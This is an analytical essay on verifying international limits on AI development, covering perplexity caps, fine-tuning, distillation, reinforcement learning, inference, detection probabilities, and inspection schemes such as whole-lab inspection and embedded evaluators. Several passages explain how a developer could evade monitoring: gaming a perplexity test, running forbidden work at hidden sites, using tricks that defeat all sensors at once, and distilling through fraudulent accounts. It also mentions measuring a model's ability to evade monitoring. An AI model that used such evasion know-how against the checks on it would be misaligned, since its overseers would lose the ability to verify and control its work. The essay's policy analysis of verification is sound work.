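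Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Ivanov fitted the Epoch scores of 19 models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, especially once companies had no other way to improve their models. Halving the pace would still be a substantial achievement, and more than a fixed computing cap would be sure to achieve.

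Cheating may be harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a developer could choose a subtler one, or train the model on a different kind of prediction task and claim a legitimate reason for doing so. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve over time.

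Even honest companies can't compare their perplexity figures directly. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Ivanov adjusted the measurements for this difference, so a shared standard could probably do the same.

### Measuring perplexity requires running the model

The probabilities in the formula come from the model, so someone has to load the weights and run the model on the test text. The operator could do this and report the result, but a rival would have little reason to believe it. A sealed computer could instead run the test and reveal only whether the model was above or below the limit. If the test always used the same text, this would be close to a comparison made without access to the weights.

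A fixed text wouldn't be secure, however, because an operator who knew it could train the model to predict that text badly and everything else well. The verifier would want to choose new text for each test, which means putting its own questions to the model. To catch subtler tricks, Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the operator had hidden. An operator that refuses to show outsiders its weights would surely refuse this too.

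凤凰网 says Kaplan would track three other measures alongside perplexity: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring these requires at least as much access as measuring perplexity. The first two require running the finished model, and the third requires the sort of internal records that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

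Without access to model weights, the verifier can check only a limit on computing, and Baker and colleagues warn that confirming compliance with such a limit doesn't establish that the limit achieves its purpose. Three years into an agreement with a cap of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors might find every chip in place and all the meters and logs consistent with the declared work. At *g* = 3, the developer could still have a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP to train when the agreement began.

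## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other gains that need little training

A developer who already has a good model can make it more capable without another large training run, even if nobody finds a better algorithm. They can fine-tune it on a small set of examples, train it on a stronger model's answers, train it by trial and error, or give it more time and better tools when people use it. Chips, meters and taps would record some activity in each case, but the agreement would often allow that activity.

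### Fine-tuning in 26 minutes

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 32 billion weights. Training on only 1,000 questions with worked solutions took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. It raised the model's score on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition from 8 of 30 problems to 15. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, puts the cost of the training at a few tens of dollars.

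At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could have performed at most

16 × 10^15 × 1,560 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

At 40% utilization the figure is about 10^19. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, the base model took about

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is close to the 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for another open model, DeepSeek-R1. The base model therefore took at least 140,000 times as much computing as the fine-tuning, and probably about 350,000 times as much. The same 16 chips would have needed about 17 years to train it.

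The next table uses the higher estimate for s1, as if the chips had run at full speed.

| Limit | FLOP | Runs the size of s1 that fit under it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: approval required | 10^22 | 400 |
| Draft treaty: further training of an existing model | 10^23 | 4,000 |
| Draft treaty: all training | 10^24 | 40,000 |
| American state laws | 10^26 | 4 million |

The run also used exactly 16 H100s, the largest set of chips that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

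To catch s1, a limit would have to be as low as about 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in seven hours. Inspectors would then have to account for every AI chip almost hour by hour, and most of what they found would be students and small companies doing ordinary work. At the site with 100,000 H100s, a run like this would take the equivalent of a quarter of a second of the whole site's time and use about 10 kilowatt-hours, as much as an average American home uses in eight hours. Even if sensors recognized the work as training, the agreement might permit it.

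Other fine-tuning runs have been similarly small. *m1* (2025) applied the same training settings to medical questions and reports that training took minutes on 8 H100s for a model with 7 billion weights, and a few hours on 16 H100s for one with 32 billion.

Inspectors could still enforce a limit on larger fine-tuning runs. 16 H100s would take about 73 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP, so inspectors could rule out a violation at a small site for a month or two by counting its chips. But to enforce a rule against fine-tuning for a particular purpose, such as designing viruses, they would need evidence about the training data or the finished model, because a forbidden run could be as small as a permitted one.

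### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The s1 model, for example, learned from worked solutions written by Google's Gemini. It scored 50% on the competition problems, not far below Gemini's 60%. Muennighoff and colleagues also compare s1 with another 32-billion-weight model that learned from 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. That model scored 72.6%, compared with R1's 79.8%.

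The student's training FLOP understate the computing behind these abilities, because they exclude both the teacher's training and the writing of the examples. Gemini wrote about 59,000 solutions, and the researchers trained the student on 1,000 of them, five times each. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. If Gemini used as many weights per token as the student, and the solutions were all about the same length, writing them took roughly four times as much computing as the fine-tuning. Gemini ran on Google's chips, where a monitor would have recorded this work as ordinary inference.

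Companies now do this on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some requests had Claude grade answers so that the developer could use the grades in reinforcement learning.

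Suppose each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, for a total of 32 billion. Training once on all of it, with a model that uses 32 billion weights per token, would take

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 3.2 × 10^10 ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

Even the combined data from all three campaigns could fit into a training run that needs no approval under the draft treaty. If the exchanges were five times as long, the run would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, still under the draft's limit for further training of an existing model. Tapping traffic at the teacher model's data center wouldn't help much either, because Google's monthly total is 15,000 times the number of tokens in this example.

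The company that runs the teacher has better evidence. Anthropic says it identified the developers from account records, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. Such records could be useful in an agreement because they don't expose the weights. But Anthropic describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with ordinary ones. And if the teacher is an openly released model, the developer can run it on its own chips, so no outside company has records.

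People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one case, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a model with 72 billion weights. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that distillation deserves particular attention because its effect is plausibly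 large and it is relatively easy to fix.

Spending records offer a little evidence. A company that copies others should need fewer experiments, so its final training runs should make up a larger share of its research and development computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share at 22.6% for MiniMax, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 9.6% for OpenAI. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

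An agreement could require developers to add the teacher's training FLOP to the student's. That would close the gap in the rules, but inspectors can't tell from chips and meters who wrote the training data. Repeating part of the training on a sealed computer could confirm that the developer used the declared text, but not that a person wrote it or that nobody had paraphrased a stronger model's answers to disguise them.

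### Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference

In reinforcement learning, the model uses inference to attempt a problem several times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then trains the model by adjusting its weights to make successful attempts more likely, and the updated model starts on the next batch of problems.

In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts often takes most of the time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that it took 49% of the time in each step for ordinary answers and 58% for longer ones. Earlier measurements they cite range from 70% to over 90%.

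The share of operations can be much lower. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts two operations per weight to generate a token, while ordinary training takes six. If the developer trains on every generated token, generation accounts for only 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 25%, of the operations. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats the amount generated and the amount used for learning as separate quantities, because a developer may discard many attempts. If the developer trains on a share *f* of the tokens, and scoring costs almost nothing, generation accounts for

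2 ÷ (2 + 6*f*).

| Share of generated tokens used for training | Generation's share of all operations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 10% | 77% |

Generation takes a larger share of the time than of the operations because the chip often has to wait for data from its memory. If chips reach 35% utilization while updating the weights but only 5% while generating, then generation takes 70% of the time when it accounts for 25% of the operations.

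An agreement has to state whether generated attempts count toward a training limit. If they don't, a developer that discards nine-tenths of its attempts could leave 77% of the operations out of its total. If they do, the verifier has to find out which inference was for training. A chip does the same work whether the model is answering a customer or attempting a practice problem, and the difference is in how the developer later uses the answer.

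Generating attempts and updating weights can also take place far apart. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, trained its own coding model. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts, and a separate cluster updated the weights. A sensor on a chip in one of the clusters that only generated attempts would have correctly classified the work as inference.

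After each step, Cursor sent the new weights to those clusters through ordinary cloud storage. The full trillion-weight model takes up roughly two terabytes, but each step changed the weights so little that the compressed differences came to only a few gigabytes. A 5-gigabyte update would take 83 minutes to arrive under the cap of 1 MB per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, which would be a serious obstacle. Under Lucid Computing's looser cap, it would take 40 seconds, so that cap might hardly matter.

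It could work better to let a site load only weights whose hash is on an approved list, because the verifier can then detect each update. The developer could respond by generating a large batch of attempts with approved weights and training on them elsewhere. Gholipour and colleagues explain that attempts from an older version of the model may need correction before a newer version can learn from them. The rule would therefore probably make reinforcement learning less effective without stopping it.

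A developer can also train a model on customers' conversations instead of practice problems. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from its users, converts their reactions into scores and releases an improved model as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the existing version, the improved model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but the inference that produced the data served paying customers, which almost any agreement would allow.

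Small updates like these can add up. If each one used 5 billion tokens, and the model used 32 billion weights per token, an update would take about 10^21 FLOP. Ten updates would reach 10^22 in about two days, and a hundred would reach 10^23 in three weeks. A verifier who judged each update separately would miss the total, so the limit has to count compute over the model's whole history, as California's does.

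### How much of training is reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning has clearly become important, though leading companies rarely publish how much of their training computing goes to it. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of improvement entirely to training done after the base model was built, with growing amounts of reinforcement learning.

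Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that 85% of the model's computing went into further training and reinforcement learning on top of an existing base model. It doesn't give a separate figure for reinforcement learning. If the other 15% was the base model's training, the later stages took 5.7 times as much computing as the base. A verifier who looked only at pretraining would have missed most of the computing.

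Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may not keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning should receive a larger share as the total budget grows. But in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most. Since nobody knows which pattern will hold for the largest models, negotiators would be safer limiting total computing than limiting any one stage. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart focused on pretraining but acknowledged that agreements might later have to focus on inference or the later stages of training.

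### More computing and better tools at use

Many models can also do better without any change to their weights by spending more tokens reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how many. In Cursor's comparison of coding models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 59.2% at its default reasoning setting and 64.3% at a higher one.

The software that gives a model files, runs its commands and returns the results also affects how well the model performs. Using its own software, Cursor tested Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, on a set of programming problems and measured a score of 65.1%. Moonshot had reported 73.0% with the same weights, though other test settings may explain some of the gap.

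More thinking time doesn't always help. Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 reason longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score rose from 50% to 57%, which is only two more problems out of 30, and further extensions eventually stopped helping. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) found that this method gives inconsistent results because the model may switch back and forth between solutions. The original Qwen model also scored lower than s1, even when its most common answer from 64 attempts at each question was used. Epoch AI thinks extra inference is often more efficient than extra reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve sometimes. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve tasks that it couldn't have solved with any amount of extra inference.

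A limit on training FLOP has no effect on gains that need little training. The verifier can still limit inference, because the compute ceiling applies to it too. If an operator may keep only 10,000 chips switched on, inspectors can check that with seals and meters. Limiting the number of tokens is harder, because a tap at the edge of the building measures only the text that leaves, and a model can reason for hours inside before sending out one sentence.

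Free inference matters most if developers use it for AI research. Suppose the site with 100,000 H100s produces 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the rate in Cankaya and colleagues' worst case. If an AI research agent needs 100 tokens per second, the site could run two million agents at once. The chip register, power meter and traffic counter might all be consistent with a site that serves customers.

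A verifier would have to read the agents' prompts and answers, or learn from people at the company, to find out what the agents were working on. It could more easily limit the computing that the agents use for experiments, as it could with human researchers. The limit would have to cover more than final training runs, which account for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development at the companies Denain and Wu studied. Much of the rest goes to experiments and generating training data.

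A cap on all inference would be simpler to check, but it would also restrict hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI. Governments would probably accept one only if they were very worried about what the research might lead to.

### Do large gains still need a large base model?

Supporters of a training limit can reply that all of these methods start from a model that took an enormous amount of computing to train, so the improvements will eventually run out if the agreement prevents larger base models. According to one version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it how to present them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes s1 as consistent with this view. This is plausible, because 1,000 examples can't contain much mathematics that the base model had never seen.

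Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 provide a harder test because both started from Kimi K2.5. Terminal-Bench measures how well a model completes tasks by typing computer commands, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists of coding problems in several programming languages.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's tests | 47.3% | 65.1% |
| Composer 2 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
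| Composer 2.5 | 69.3% | 79.8% |

Composer 2.5 came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on both tests. Moonshot reports higher scores for Kimi K2.5 than the table does, at 50.8% and 73.0%, so the table probably overstates the improvement. Even so, further training brought Kimi K2.5, an openly released model, level with a leading closed model in coding.

Cursor found that reinforcement learning raised both the average score and the best score over several attempts at each problem. The higher best score suggests that the model could now solve problems it had previously failed on every attempt, although Cursor measured this only for coding.

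But Composer 2.5 needed far more additional computing than s1 did. If Kimi K2.5 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the added training took about 1.7 × 10^25, far above the draft treaty's limit for changing an existing model. That training would take more than six months on 1,000 H100s, so a small hidden site would struggle to do it quickly. Cursor also decided it needed a better base model, and announced that it was training a much larger one from scratch with ten times as much total computing. Base models evidently limit what later training can achieve, though the limit may be well above what the base can do at first.

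The reply is weaker for models that are already public, because anyone can download their weights and skip the expensive stage. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Developers on both sides would have a use for open models, since *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers already build products on Chinese ones.

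An agreement signed now would leave everyone with base models only three to six months behind the best closed ones. A limit on new training could still prevent better base models, and a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would rule out another model like Composer 2.5 if inspectors could enforce it. Fine-tuning runs like s1, modest distillation and heavier use of existing models would continue below any threshold inspectors could check.

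The agreement would also have to stop developers from publishing the weights of new, more capable models. Otherwise, those small gains would build on a more capable model each year. Inspectors could notice a public release without meters, but the weights couldn't be recalled by then. A developer could also secretly give a copy to an ally.

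## Whether this evidence is enough for an agreement

Evidence from chips, power and data-center monitoring can't show who wrote a model's training data, whether someone fine-tuned an open model on a few chips, or what two million AI agents are working on. Whether an agreement could work despite these gaps depends on what it limits and how much doubt its members will accept.

The parties to an agreement will have to accept some uncertainty about compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, quotes 1988 testimony by George Shultz, then US secretary of state, on a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," Shultz said, but he testified that the treaty's layers of checks would be enough.

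For an agreement to work, a government tempted to cheat has to expect cheating to leave it worse off, and the other members have to find out in time to respond. Honest members should rarely face false accusations. The checks also can't reveal more than members are willing to share, or nobody will sign.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Cankaya, in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, borrows a condition from cryptography. It applies to a cheat who wants to stay hidden, and it says that cheating is deterred when

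chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

To deter a violation, the loss from being caught has to be at least 1.7 times the gain from the violation if the verifier would catch 60% of violations, and at least five times the gain if it would catch 20%.

This version assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even when caught. If the others can stop a forbidden training run before it finishes, a cheat who gets caught gains nothing. For a chance of detection *p*, the condition then becomes

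*p* × cost > (1 − *p*) × gain.

| Chance of detection | Cost needed if detection comes too late | Cost needed if detection comes in time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 × gain | 4 × gain |
| 60% | 1.7 × gain | 0.7 × gain |
| 94% | 1.06 × gain | 0.06 × gain |

Early detection matters most when the possible gain is enormous. A government that expects superintelligence to make it permanently dominant may not fear sanctions afterward, because by then nobody could impose them. But a high chance of losing the training run halfway through might still deter it.

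Whether detection comes in time depends on how fast the chips could finish a training run. Suppose an alarm takes a week, inspectors need two more weeks to confirm it, and governments take another month to agree on a response, about 51 days in total. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 117 days on 10,000 H100s, which would leave the other governments about two months to stop it. On 100,000 H100s, the run takes 12 days, so the operator could copy the weights to another country before the inspectors finished their report.

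Scher and colleagues considered this problem when they drafted their treaty. They acknowledge that leaving AI chips in existence might make the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build what the agreement forbids after deciding to abandon it, too short. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. They rely on governments being willing to act quickly, and a meter can't make governments willing.

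A verifier does have the advantage, as Cankaya points out, that it only has to catch a cheat once. If it has a 2% chance of noticing a forbidden run on any given day, it has a 91% chance of noticing one that lasts 117 days, but only a 22% chance for one that lasts 12 days. These figures assume that the chance of detection each day is independent of what happened on earlier days. In practice, a trick that worked yesterday will probably work today, and Cankaya warns that a government could practice on a secret copy of the monitoring equipment until it had a trick that worked reliably.

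### Three methods that each catch 60%

Suppose a verifier has three methods, such as a power meter, a network tap and interviews with staff, and each catches 60% of violations. If their failures are independent, all three miss a given violation with probability 0.4^3, or 6.4%, so together they catch about 94%.

The result is much worse if one trick can defeat all three methods. In the next table, each method still succeeds 60% of the time, but some of the failures come from a shared trick.

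| Chance that the cheat has a trick that defeats all three | Violations caught by at least one method |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% |

In the last row, every failure comes from a trick that defeats all three methods, so the second and third methods add nothing. If a cheater is certain to have such a trick, the chance of detection is zero, however well the methods performed in tests.

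The simplest way to evade all the sensors at once is to do the forbidden run at a hidden site. A power meter, a network tap and a chip log at a declared site may fail independently when the run takes place there, but all three miss a run at a hidden site. A cheater will choose wherever detection is least likely, so a verifier that catches 94% of violations at declared sites and 30% at hidden ones should expect to catch 30%, even if it adds a fourth sensor at the declared sites.

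Baker and colleagues therefore recommend building up to six separate layers, each with some means of covering every way of evading the limits. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and spying by national intelligence agencies. A mix of the two kinds should have fewer shared weaknesses, because an engineer who knows that a meter reading was forged could still report it. But the layers aren't fully independent, because a determined government could both choose loyal engineers and attack the equipment.

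False alarms also add up. If each of the three methods wrongly flags 1% of honest sites, a verifier that investigates every alarm will investigate about 3% of honest sites. If the errors are independent, waiting until two methods agree cuts false alarms to 0.03%, but it also cuts detection from 94% to 65%. A sensible compromise would be to ask a few simple questions after one alarm and do intrusive inspections only when a second method agrees.

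Cankaya expects the harder problem to be deciding what an alarm means. A fingerprint might fail to match because someone cheated, because of a software fault, or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. Detection doesn't deter much if a cheat can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but a verifier who treats every malfunction as cheating will soon cause the agreement to collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that always ends with a finding of either error or malice, but leaves open how to design such a series.

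### Broad access to the machines

Harack and colleagues are among the more optimistic. They judge that governments can't verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve quickly. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover.

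In their scheme, the operator's equipment produces fingerprints of all the data, code and weights it uses. The operator later sends the real files to a neutral data center that the parties jointly build and guard. The center confirms that the files match the fingerprints and tests whether the work followed the rules. The fingerprints could come from confidential computing on the chips or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that if one had a flaw, the other would still work. They think governments might deploy devices outside the chips after as little as several months of concentrated work, whereas adding new features to the chips would take years.

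They would use inspectors and interviews alongside the equipment, but they don't think an agreement should depend on them, because people can be unreliable and create security risks of their own.

The five-year answer is encouraging, but it depends on more than chip counts and meters. The neutral data center reads the weights and runs tests that the verifier chose and kept secret from the operator. That goes beyond verification without access to the weights, even if no person sees them.

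Scher and colleagues are more confident about the present because they want to verify something simpler. In 2025 they wrote that their treaty would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it at that time. The treaty mainly limits the size of training runs, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, so governments wouldn't have to wait for better sensors.

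The treaty relies on people to reveal forbidden research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in a declared run would be evidence of forbidden research, even if no witness came forward. These checks wouldn't catch a country that developed an algorithm and kept it for later, but they would make the algorithm hard to use in the meantime.

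Scher and colleagues caution that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough. They say governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures.

That condition may already be failing. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation (Amodei, 2026). If Amodei is right, the treaty would need new rules for inference to be sufficient again. Even without them, it would still prevent the largest training runs, which is a substantial benefit.

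### A record of every piece of work

Cankaya doubts that totals would be enough even if they were exact. A verifier might know how many operations went into training a model and what share of a site's chips were running inference, but still not know whether the operator had obeyed the rules that matter. Cankaya's examples include requiring developers to run only models that have passed agreed tests, and banning the use of models for fraud or covert influence campaigns. A site could break either rule without changing its power use.

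Cankaya therefore wants the operator's equipment to leave a record from which a verifier could identify every forward pass, including when it ran and on which chip. A system that could detect a permitted model doing a forbidden job could also detect a forbidden model or a hidden training run, because those leave larger differences in the record. If the rules changed, the parties could write new checking software without replacing any hardware, which would be a great advantage because a limit on AI can be out of date within two years.

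With a sealed room at the operator's site, confidential data would never leave the site, even encrypted, whereas Harack and colleagues would send it to a neutral data center. But the sealed room still has to run the model, so the most cautious operators may object to both designs.

Cankaya would like the equipment to cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors, and to be ready within weeks or months of a decision. This seems ambitious for a system that doesn't yet exist and would have to screen millions of jobs a day.

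Companies have started to build parts of a verification system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware firm's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200s. Amodo has a commercial interest in whether verification works. Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Tests controlled by outsiders are the right way to find out whether verification works.

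Amodo would have the parties agree on a short list of claims to check, such as "these chips are only running inference", and withhold everything else. This exposes less information than Cankaya's complete record, but the parties may need different equipment if they later want to check a different claim.

### People inside the companies

Inspectors inside a company could read its plans instead of inferring them from its electricity use. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes the boldest version of this argument. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centers, question employees, and read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

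Much of this material already exists. Companies keep logs of experiments, and AI Frontiers says most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search it all for signs of a violation.

The inspectors could check rules that power meters can't. They could check whether the jobs using the most computing were research into more capable AI, whether a model was fine-tuned on medicine or hacking, and whether the fine-tuning examples came from a rival's model. They could also limit how long AI agents may work without supervision. A developer can hide these kinds of activity below a FLOP threshold, so the proposal fills the largest gap in the computing evidence for declared companies.

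Whole-lab inspection doesn't help with a company that nobody has declared. AI Frontiers proposes finding hidden projects mainly from chip makers' records, so inspection still depends on counting chips, which is difficult for those sold years ago. Someone who fine-tuned an open model on 16 chips in a private office would escape the inspectors and the chip count.

One objection is that a rival's inspectors would learn nearly everything. AI Frontiers replies that rivals can already learn most of it, because employees change jobs and share discoveries on internal message boards, and governments can bribe staff or break into networks. This is partly convincing, but stealing secrets is slow and uncertain, while an inspector with a password could read the whole code repository in an afternoon. A company with a large lead would lose much more from inspection than from occasional leaks, and its government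 would probably know that.

Whistleblowers and interviews expose less, because the verifier hears only what someone chooses to reveal. Baker and colleagues favor whistleblower programs with a narrow scope, in which employees report violations privately to the verifier and nobody publishes the details. Such programs need no new technology, so governments could start them soon. A secret run on 100,000 chips would need many engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might talk, but a small fine-tuning job might need only two loyal people. Interviews have a similar weakness, since they work only if some of those involved lie badly. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it.

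Amodei's proposal is milder than whole-lab inspection. In the September essay, Amodei called on AI companies to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and described this as the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. There is a precedent in banking, where some regulators place supervisors among a bank's staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes making embedded evaluators one of five principles of American legislation. Amodei opposes a pause in AI development and wants the evaluators to support a slower pace.

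Anthropic has started letting outside evaluators see evidence that it can't make public, and the evaluators publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, and that some information, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

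The public then has to trust the evaluators, especially when the company can redact what they write. In METR's case, Anthropic couldn't hide that it had redacted something. METR had the right to disclose when its findings depended heavily on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. People inside a company can learn far more than a meter shows, but they may still disagree about what it means. Even with this access, METR's researchers found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

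A report from METR, an American nonprofit, might satisfy American regulators. It would be less likely to satisfy the Chinese government, which can't check the redacted parts and has no reason to assume that METR is independent. Amodei treats coordination with China as a separate step and doesn't suggest placing Chinese officials at Anthropic.

### Where the answers part

Supporters of all three approaches agree that someone must track the chips. They disagree about whether limiting large training runs is enough. If it is, chip counts and inspectors in the data centers can provide much of the verification. If an agreement also has to control research, fine-tuning or the use of existing models, either a person or a sealed machine has to read the content of the work done on the chips.

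| Approach | What people from outside learn | What machines read for them |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Where the chips are, the code for larger permitted runs, and what researchers say in interviews | Chip activity, once suitable features exist |
| Harack and colleagues | How the hardware is arranged, and test results | Weights, code and data, in a neutral data center |
| Cankaya's system overview | Hashes and agreed verdicts | Weights, code and data, in a sealed room on the operator's site |
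| AI Frontiers' whole-lab inspection | Code, messages, work logs and chip records | The same material, searched by AI agents |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Much of what employees know, though the company can redact their reports | Nothing further required |

The approaches that reveal the least to people also need the most new equipment. Governments that wanted an agreement next year would have to rely mainly on chip counts, inspectors and interviews. They could replace some of the people with sealed machines as the machines became trustworthy. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to start preparing verification measures now.

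### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

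Suppose, for illustration, that there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. Inspecting three tremors at random would give a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and inspecting seven would give a 55% chance. Seismologists could improve those estimates, but their expertise couldn't settle whether 28% was enough. That depended on how much harm a few secret tests would do and how much the inspectors might learn about Soviet defenses.

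Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so the difference of four inspections a year was not the only obstacle to a complete ban. The treaty they eventually agreed on did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

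Negotiators on AI could similarly limit only training runs too large to hide and leave out fine-tuning, distillation and inference. Such a treaty would be much easier to verify, but developers would have a strong reason to put their effort into whatever it left out.

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, so it may not offer a way around this choice. Daley builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival to judge whether it is complying, but the same access may reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later conflict. AI makes this problem worse because better analysis extracts more of both kinds of information from the same readings. If the parties restrict the readings to protect secrets, they leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic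 opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more access.

AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused whole-lab inspection or later threw the inspectors out, the other could slow that country's AI development by sabotaging chip suppliers or corrupting training data. Inspectors who had spent a year inside the rival's companies would know where such an attack would do the most damage. A government might refuse them for that reason alone, even if it did not intend to cheat.

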